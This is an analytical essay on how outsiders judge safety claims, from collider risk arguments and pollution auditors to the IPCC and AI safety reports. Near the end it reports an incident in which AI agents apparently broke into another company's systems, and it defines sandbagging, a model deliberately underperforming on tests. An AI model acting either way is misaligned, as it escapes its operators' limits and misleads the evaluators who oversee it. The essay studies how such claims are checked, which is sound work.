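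Germany's Constitutional Court came closest to addressing the scientific question. In 2010 it rejected a complaint because the woman who brought it had not given a coherent account of how the disaster could happen. The court held that general distrust of physical laws was not enough. This is a reasonable way to keep out baseless claims, but it requires complainants, who are rarely specialists, to make a specialist's argument.

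Physicists reported receiving frightened emails and even death threats as the start of the Large Hadron Collider approached. CERN sent the first beams round the ring on 10 September 2008 but did not collide them, so the world's survival that day, which people joked about, was no evidence that collisions were safe. A fault shut the machine down nine days later, and the first collisions took place in November 2009.

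### The chance that the argument is wrong

When physicists calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the figure assumes that their argument is sound. Ord and his co-authors expressed this in a formula, where X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or someone has made an arithmetic mistake. The formula applies to any safety argument, including a safety case for an AI system (a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use).

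Suppose that the claimed risk is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the claimed risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the claimed risk makes almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. If that were the claimed risk and the two numbers for a flaw stayed the same, the total would still be about one in a million. But if the claimed risk were 10%, the correction would be too small to matter.

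Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate roughly how often scientific arguments are flawed. In biomedicine, between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would probably be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Some retractions are for fraud, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may be more reliable, but physicists have also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

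A safety argument with many steps can go wrong in many places. An influential paper on strangelets at an earlier American collider needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the claimed risk.

### Whether these numbers are only guesses

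The last two numbers in the example are guesses, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to know them accurately. Retractions give some idea of the chance of a flaw, but there is almost no data on the chance of disaster given a flaw. If that chance is one in a billion rather than one in 1,000, the total falls back to about one in a billion, as originally claimed.

They replied by working backwards from the risk people would accept. The world had about 6.5 billion people in 2008, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, the chance of a disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of a disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

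This seems too pessimistic. If an argument for safety is flawed, people are left with what they had reason to believe without it, and the flaw itself is not evidence of danger. A black hole could destroy the Earth only if several speculative ideas were all true, so physicists had some reason to put the chance well below 0.15% even before anyone wrote a safety report.

The earlier collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than people had assumed, since nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had not survived. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, even lower than before. The conclusion still held after the correction, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

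The objection also doesn't justify taking the report's figure at face value, because assuming that the chance of a flaw makes no difference is a bold guess too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough expert judgments, since doing nothing is also a choice. Even a reader who is 90% sure that Ord and colleagues are wrong should raise their estimate a lot. In Ord and colleagues' example, that reader's estimate would be 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million.

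Some critics worry that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. The collider was different because people had described a way it could cause a disaster, however improbable.

A second argument can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk in the example then falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. The risk falls less if the same flaw could affect both arguments.

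Giddings and Mangano's third step depends on the ages of stars, so it would still hold if they were wrong about evaporation. But all three steps come from the same two physicists and draw on related theories of gravity, so multiplying their chances of failure would make the collider seem safer than the evidence shows. The case for the collider's safety is much stronger than it would be with only one argument, but not strong enough to justify a risk estimate like 10⁻⁴⁰.

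## What makes an independent checker believable

An independent checker is a person or body that tests a claim and does not belong to the party that made it. Few of the people who believed the Large Hadron Collider was safe had followed the argument about neutron stars. At most, they knew that outside scientists had reviewed it for CERN's council. Relying on a checker still takes trust, but it can replace a question that non-specialists can't answer with questions they can. For example, a shopper who can't judge a toaster's wiring may be able to find out who tested the toaster, who paid for the test, and what happens to laboratories that pass dangerous toasters.

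A pass is good evidence only if a dangerous toaster would probably have failed. For that, the checker needs five things:

| What the checker needs | What can happen without it | What a non-specialist can see |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The checker misses faults | Qualifications, and sometimes a track record |
| Access | The maker chooses what the checker sees | Little, unless the checker publishes what it examined |
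| No stake in the result | The checker overlooks faults to please someone | Usually who chooses and pays the checker |
| Freedom to publish | The maker buries bad results | Whether the checker has published unwelcome results before |
| A penalty for false reports | Lying or guessing costs the checker nothing | Whether any checker has lost a licence or paid a fine |

Checkers' freedom to publish matters even if they are all honest. Suppose that a safe toaster always passes a laboratory's test and a dangerous one has a 30% chance of passing. A single pass is then 3.3 times as likely for a safe toaster as for a dangerous one (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.3). If the manufacturer quietly commissions tests from five independent laboratories and publishes only a pass, a dangerous toaster has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of getting at least one. The ratio falls to 1.2, even though all five laboratories reported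 their results honestly to the manufacturer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits by outside firms for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Even someone who knew no chemistry could have suspected from these figures that some auditors weren't taking the measurements.

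In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half the plants, chosen at random, had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

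The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

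The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. Both would have clustered there if the cause were innocent, such as factories cleaning up only as much as the law required or the regulator setting the limit where most factories already were. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wanted only to protect clients would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

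At plants under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limit across all the pollutants, while the colleges found 56%. The new system cut this 29-point gap by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

Suppose auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it. Under the old system, they passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, no better than that of one of Condorcet's judges. Under the new system, they passed about 14% of such readings, and the ratio rose to about 7.

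About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, gives the overall fall as 28%. The average reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the control group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

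The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for these plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on the results.

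### How far the Gujarat result carries

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

Firms usually choose their own auditors, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) nevertheless doubts that anyone needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that auditors do better when the firms they audit don't choose them. He thinks the old system was so bad that almost any reform would have looked good beside it, which is a fair point about the size of the effect.

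Audits of working conditions show a similar pattern. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, so independence would not be enough if the auditors didn't know what to look for.

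Carbon offsets are a harder case. An offset is a credit for emissions that a project has supposedly prevented, for example by protecting a forest. The auditor has to judge how much forest people would have cut down without the project, and no second team can measure that. Cynthia Giles, who studies these audits, said in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that she had counted over 100 judgments by auditors in a single audit. Assigning auditors at random would remove one motive for leniency, but auditors would still have to make all those judgments.

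Giles and the legal scholar Cary Coglianese looked at 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the auditors still active with Verra, the largest registry of voluntary credits, had approved at least one of them. Verra objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers chose these 95 from its 2,485 registered projects because they knew the projects were faulty. The objection has some force, because an auditor that had approved 26 projects picked at random would have about a 64% chance of having approved at least one of the 95. Better evidence of a general problem is Giles and Coglianese's warning in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions.

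### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Agencies originally sold ratings to investors. In 1970 they began charging the issuers of the debt instead, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a US Senate inquiry. Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest agencies, each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. From July 2007 they downgraded the vast majority of their AAA ratings on such securities to junk.

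The Senate investigators blamed the agencies' drive for market share and pressure from the investment banks, but also poor models and too few staff. The models underestimated how many homeowners would default together if house prices fell across the country, the kind of common-cause failure that can invalidate a fault tree. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake.

Payment also seems to have mattered. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In another study, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

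Investors could easily have learned who paid for the ratings, but many had little reason to care. The law required banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, so they needed the rating whether or not they believed it. Regulators relied on the ratings too. Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs* reports that Mary Schapiro, then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, admitted her agency had wrongly assumed AAA securities would stay easy to sell. The 2010 financial reform law did little to change who pays for ratings, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

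### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Congress allows the FAA to delegate part of its certification work to manufacturers, so some of the people checking the plane for the government were Boeing employees. Few outsiders could match their competence and access. But they were not independent, and passengers who saw a government certificate couldn't tell which parts the FAA's own staff had examined.

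The official inquiry led to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which staff of the Democratic majority wrote. The committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing had not classed MCAS as safety-critical, and this made the FAA less likely to examine it closely, according to Good Morning America. The investigators also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who were checking the plane for the FAA knew about this test but didn't tell the agency.

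More independence would not have fixed every problem with the FAA's certification of the 737 Max. The agency's managers sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The plane also met the certification rules, but the committee's chairman said "it was compliant and not safe". A checker who only compares a product with a standard can't catch a danger that the standard leaves out.

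The FAA's head told Congress that the system of delegating work to manufacturers was not broken, though he accepted that it could improve. In defence of delegation, flying had become much safer over the decades it was in use, and the agency would struggle to hire enough engineers to do everything itself. A law passed in December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over who does the work, and made it an offence for managers to interfere with the people doing it.

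### What peer review catches

Editors of scientific journals send each paper to a few specialists, usually unpaid, who check it and advise on whether to publish it. These reviewers are mostly competent and don't work for the authors, although they may be their friends or rivals. They rarely see the raw data, their reports are often confidential, and they face no penalty for a careless review.

Researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish and sent the altered paper to 420 reviewers. Those who replied noticed two on average. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent about 600 of the journal's reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3 errors per paper, and a short training course made little difference.

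If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error, three reviewers working independently would find 1 − 0.71³ = 64% of the errors between them. In practice they would find fewer, because some errors are easier to spot and the reviewers would tend to find the same ones.

These counts may make reviewers look worse than they are, since a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. But William Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent an invented paper to about 200 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal, and 68% didn't notice that its results did not support its conclusions. Most reviewers still advised against accepting it as it stood. All three tests used medical papers and are at least 18 years old, so reviewers today may do better or worse.

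Reviewers have even less chance of catching invented data. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,000 COVID-19 patients based on hospital records from a small company called Surgisphere. Within days, readers noticed that it listed more deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by then. Three of the four authors retracted the paper two weeks after publication, when Surgisphere refused to let outside auditors see the records. The reviewers had judged the paper as written, and they would have needed access to the data to tell whether the patients existed.

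### Who checks the checker

The Lancet's reviewers needed checking too, and so would anyone who checked them. In Gujarat, the colleges checked the auditors and the researchers relied on the colleges. This chain has no natural end, but each further round of checking can be smaller if it covers only a sample of the last. An auditor who files ten false readings, with a 20% chance of a re-check on each, has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of facing at least one. If a re-check always exposes a false reading, an auditor can expect to lose by lying once the penalty is more than five times the gain. A second body could then repeat one in 20 of the colleges' readings by visiting only 1% of the original sites, though someone would still have to trust that body.

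Rival checkers make a fault harder to hide because the maker has to convince all of them, but the effect depends on what they compete for. Short and Toffel reviewed earlier studies in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* and found that more competition went with more lenient checking. Auditors who compete for a factory's business have a reason to be lenient, whereas a checker who works for an insurer or a competitor may gain from finding a fault. When rival checkers disagree, non-specialists again face Goldman's problem of choosing between two experts.

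Liability gives checkers a reason to be careful even when nobody is watching them. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle American government claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay $864 million two years later. Together, that is less than half of the nearly $5 billion that issuers paid the rating agencies in 2006, according to Brookings. Penalties also depend on someone discovering the mistake. Bad mortgage ratings proved wrong within a few years, but a checker who wrongly approves a reactor with a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of a meltdown will probably retire before one happens. To deter that checker, a regulator has to punish careless work before an accident, and only another specialist can recognise it.

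A regulator can also let outsiders see the results. Readers who know no chemistry could notice that many readings fall just under the limit, or that re-checks keep contradicting the same auditor. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also required re-checks. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment but leave the payment of fees to later guidelines. The rules forbid auditors to disclose information about a project without authorisation, so people living near a factory will depend on officials to publish the readings.

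## How policymakers use claims they cannot check

Most policymakers know no more chemistry than the people who live next to a factory, but they have more ways to get information and advice. Officials in Gujarat can order a factory to let an inspector in, which its neighbours can't do. A minister has staff to read the studies and scientific advisers to phone. A regulator can demand a company's test results, and a committee of the US Congress can question the company's executives under oath. Policymakers still need someone who can understand the answers. Congress had an office that explained technical subjects to its members for two decades, but closed it in 1995.

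Policymakers also have to decide for other people, often by a fixed date. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment where specialists disagree, but a minister who postpones a ban allows the product in the meantime. The political risks are also unequal, because banning a safe product angers its producers at once, while the harm from allowing a dangerous one may not appear until after the next election.

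A minister can sometimes make a decision without knowing whether a claim is true. Suppose banning a product would cost £1 billion, and would prevent £20 billion of damage if the product is dangerous. The ban is worth its cost on average if the chance of danger is above 1/20, or 5%. If an adviser says only that there is "no proof of harm", the minister still doesn't know whether the chance is above 5%.

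### What officials do with uncertain results

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people who work on aid programmes take account of uncertainty in study results. They recruited 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw results from two hypothetical studies, and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and how wide the margins of error were.

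In the simplest case, a reader should give a new study this much weight, and give the rest to their earlier estimate:

k = (variance of the earlier estimate) / (variance of the earlier estimate + variance of the study's result)

Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a gain of 5. If the study's standard error is also 1, k is 1/(1 + 1), so the official should move 50% of the way from 2 to 5, to a new estimate of 3.5. If the standard error is 3, k is 1/(1 + 9), so the official should move only 10% of the way, to 2.3.

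Participants gave about 17 percentage points more weight to good news than to bad, although the gap was smaller and could have been chance when Vivalt and Coville excluded more of the unusual answers. Participants also seemed to adjust too little for the margin of error, but this was statistically clear in only one of three analyses. The researchers calculated that, with both biases, a typical participant who read six studies would expect a gain of 4.5 points where an unbiased reader would expect 4.1. The participant's range of plausible values would also be about 31% too narrow.

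Participants gave some weight to uncertainty. When 308 of them divided real money between programmes and further research, those who saw wide margins of error for cash transfers gave that programme a share 8.4 percentage points smaller.

The policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the groups, but their sample of about 85 policymakers may have been too small to detect a modest one. Senior officials often rely on briefings from people like these participants, so a minister who never reads a study could still pick up the bias from staff.

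Advisers may be able to reduce the problem by changing how they present results. In a follow-up, 877 online workers responded more sensibly to a study's sample size than to a margin of error that carried the same information.

### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with local politicians in Brazil. In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, could learn the results of studies of early childhood programmes by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. About three quarters changed their beliefs after seeing a result.

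Hjort and colleagues found no clear bias towards good news. But the larger studies they used had found smaller effects, so officials who rightly gave larger studies more weight would have seemed to favour bad news. When the researchers analysed large and small studies separately, they estimated that officials gave good news 10 to 12 percentage points of extra weight, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Their results are therefore compatible with Vivalt and Coville's.

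In the second experiment, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. Several trials had shown that such letters get more people to pay. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers asked the municipalities whether they used reminders. In the control group, 32% said they did.

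Attending raised this share by an estimated 10 percentage points, with plausible values from about zero to 21. Because keener mayors may have been more likely to attend, the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not. An invitation raised the share by about four points, and the researchers scaled up this difference to account for those who were invited but did not attend.

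This is still rare evidence that research changed what governments did. But the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and the mayors heard about them at an event run by an organisation they trusted. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a bare recommendation would have worked as well. If so, the mayors were relying on the speaker rather than weighing the evidence.

Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to studies that only observe what happens. Experiments usually give better evidence of cause, so officials who ignore the difference can be misled by a large observational study.

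### Which research each party cites

Politicians can also look for research after they have made up their minds. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined about 49,000 documents from US congressional committees and 191,000 from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as those from right-leaning ones.

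The two sides also cited mostly different papers. Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both, compared with the 12% to 13% expected if party had made no difference. A follow-up by Furnas and Wang (2026), *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, looked more closely at the shared papers. They made up 6.7% of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics united in science*.

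Part of the gap arises because the parties work on different subjects, but it remains when they write about the same one. One left-leaning and one right-leaning think tank each published a paper on the minimum wage. Together the papers cited 62 studies, only one of which appeared in both. The left-leaning paper mostly cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, and the right-leaning paper cited research on lost jobs. Even if every study were sound, a legislator who read only one of the papers would get a misleading picture.

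Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, lobbyists and judges. In the survey, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Distrust may therefore explain some of the difference in citations. But a citation in a public document is weak evidence that the research influenced a decision, because staff may have added it to support a position their party already held.

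### How the climate panel gets governments to agree on a text

Committees that each cite their own studies have no shared account of what the research as a whole shows. Two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to provide one for climate science. It does no research of its own. It produces each report in three stages:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate specialists. The panel's bureau, a group of scientists elected by the governments, chooses the authors.
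2. Outside specialists comment on a first draft, and specialists and governments comment on a second. The authors have to respond to every comment, and separate review editors check that they do.
3. The authors draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through it line by line until nobody objects, with authors in the room to reject any wording that the full report doesn't support.

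For the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on the physical science, 234 scientists assessed over 14,000 publications and dealt with about 78,000 review comments. Mistakes can still get through review on this scale. A 2007 IPCC report claimed that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date with no sound basis. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors left it in.

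The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed terms for uncertainty in its reports. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how far specialists agree. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that people read these probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, even when they have the definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the misreading.

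Supporters of line-by-line approval of IPCC summaries argue that it gives governments a stake in the text. In 2021 delegates from every member government, including major oil exporters, accepted a sentence calling it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. A government that later disputes this has to explain why its delegates agreed. But approval binds governments only loosely. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary their delegates had approved two months earlier.

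Critics say that approval weakens the text because any government can delay it. The economist Robert Stavins helped lead the chapter on international cooperation for the 2014 report. He wrote afterwards that delegates had accepted his part of the summary only after almost 75% of it was removed. Delegates also removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income.

These cuts are good evidence that approval can remove useful material, but they came from the part of the report closest to the treaty negotiations. The full chapters kept the deleted text, though few ministers read them. Some cautious passages also come from the authors rather than from governments. In 2007 the panel projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, leaving out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because the authors thought the published research was too weak to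 put a number on it.

### Negotiating where science ends

Sorting countries by income affects who is expected to pay in climate talks, even though it looks like a matter of statistics. Sheila Jasanoff studied disputes of this kind in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about the scientists who advise American regulators. She argued that no clear line separates science from policy in such work, because regulators need answers before researchers have settled the question. Advisers and officials therefore negotiate where to draw the line.

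One of her cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban it as a possible cause of cancer, but dropped the proposal after its scientific panel judged the animal studies too flawed to support an estimate of the risk. The panel had answered a scientific question about the quality of the studies. In effect, it had also decided whether flawed studies are enough to ban a chemical that children eat, which depends on how much risk people should accept while they wait for better studies. In 1989, after new tests and a public outcry, the manufacturer withdrew Alar from food crops.

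Jasanoff thought advice worked best when scientists and officials settled the boundary between their roles, sometimes leaving it vague enough for both to accept. She did not think the remedy was to hand such decisions to scientists, or to let the public argue out every technical point. Her view is realistic about how agencies reach decisions, but a vague boundary also lets ministers present their own choice as a scientific finding, much as British ministers did with the Southwood report on BSE.

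### The International AI Safety Report

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned a similar assessment of artificial intelligence, the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second full edition came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 specialists contributed, and the British government provided the staff. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, who commented on drafts. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

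Yoshua Bengio's team kept the final say over the International AI Safety Report, so no government could delete a paragraph, as delegates did with an IPCC report in 2014. This also means that no government has agreed to the wording. The report takes about a year to produce, while the IPCC's take five or more. Even a year proved too long, so the team published two shorter updates in late 2025.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" over how quickly governments should act. If they act before the evidence is good, they may choose measures that don't work, but if they wait, the harm may come first. The report makes no policy recommendations. Where specialists disagree, as they do about whether people could lose control of AI systems, it describes the competing views and the evidence for each. This is more honest than averaging the views, but an official who has to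 decide whether a risk is above 5% will not find the answer in the report.

A group advising California's governor cited the first edition in 2025, and the state's legislature drew on that group's work for a law on advanced AI later that year. The citation shows that the advisers had read the report, but they might have made the same recommendations without it. The 2026 edition served as background for an AI summit in New Delhi, but it is harder to name a government decision that followed from it.

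### Warnings given in person

In September 2026 several specialists and company heads took their warnings directly to politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for members of Congress on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed three speakers beforehand: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

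When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Geoffrey Hinton said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Sanders said afterwards that members of Congress felt growing urgency, as Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports. But only one Republican senator attended, according to Fourlis's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), and AI legislation remained stalled in the Senate while the House left for its election recess.

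A week later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council, along with Bengio. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could be a risk to "humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly. He asked for common testing standards and a system for reporting serious incidents. Britain, France and China each called for some form of stronger oversight, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), while the United States opposed a global regulator. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that President Trump had rejected global control of AI the day before. Before the meeting, the United States and China had also begun discussing how to notify each other of serious AI incidents, so any agreement on that would be poor evidence that the speeches worked.

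A company head's warning that his own technology is dangerous would be strong evidence if it went against his interest, but his interest is hard to identify, as with the general who says his army is too weak. Such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is, and new rules may burden smaller rivals more. Bengio, who does not run an AI company, told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

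Hinton gave no probability with his estimate of a year, and a senator could not tell from it how many other specialists agreed. Surveys of AI researchers show wide disagreement about the danger, and a written assessment would have had to report it. But the 2026 edition of the safety report came out five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it could not cover the break-in, which Cotra had studied first-hand.

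The briefing left no transcript, and nobody testified under oath. A Senate committee could instead have held a public hearing and demanded OpenAI's records of the incident, which other specialists could then have checked.

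## What AI developers claim about safety and what outsiders can check

Without a hearing like that, senators learn most of what they know about AI systems from the companies that build them. Frontier developers, the companies behind the most capable general-purpose systems, usually publish a system card with each new model, reporting their tests and their judgments about its safety. When a developer calls a model safe, it may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop people from misusing it, or that it won't act against its instructions. Each claim needs different evidence, and some are easier for outsiders to test.

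| Claim | Usual evidence | What would refute it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Testers try to get it to show the ability, and fail | One clear success | People with a version that has no safeguards |
| Safeguards stop misuse | Testers try to get round them, and the developer counts what its filters catch | A reliable way round them, or misuse that they missed | Any user, in part, but only the developer can search for missed misuse |
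| The model won't act against instructions | Its behaviour in simulated situations and in monitored use | A serious breach, in a test or in real use | Mainly the developer, which holds the records |

A model can be safe in one of these ways and not in another. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that Anthropic released under two names in November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Both have the same underlying abilities, so the case for releasing Fable to everyone depends on its safeguards.

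### Why failing to find an ability doesn't prove its absence

One success proves that a model has an ability, but a model can fail for many reasons. The testers may have worded the task badly, given the model poor tools or stopped too soon. The model may have refused the task, which is why testers want a version without safeguards. OpenAI gave a "railfree" version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. A model could also deliberately perform below its real ability, which specialists call sandbagging.

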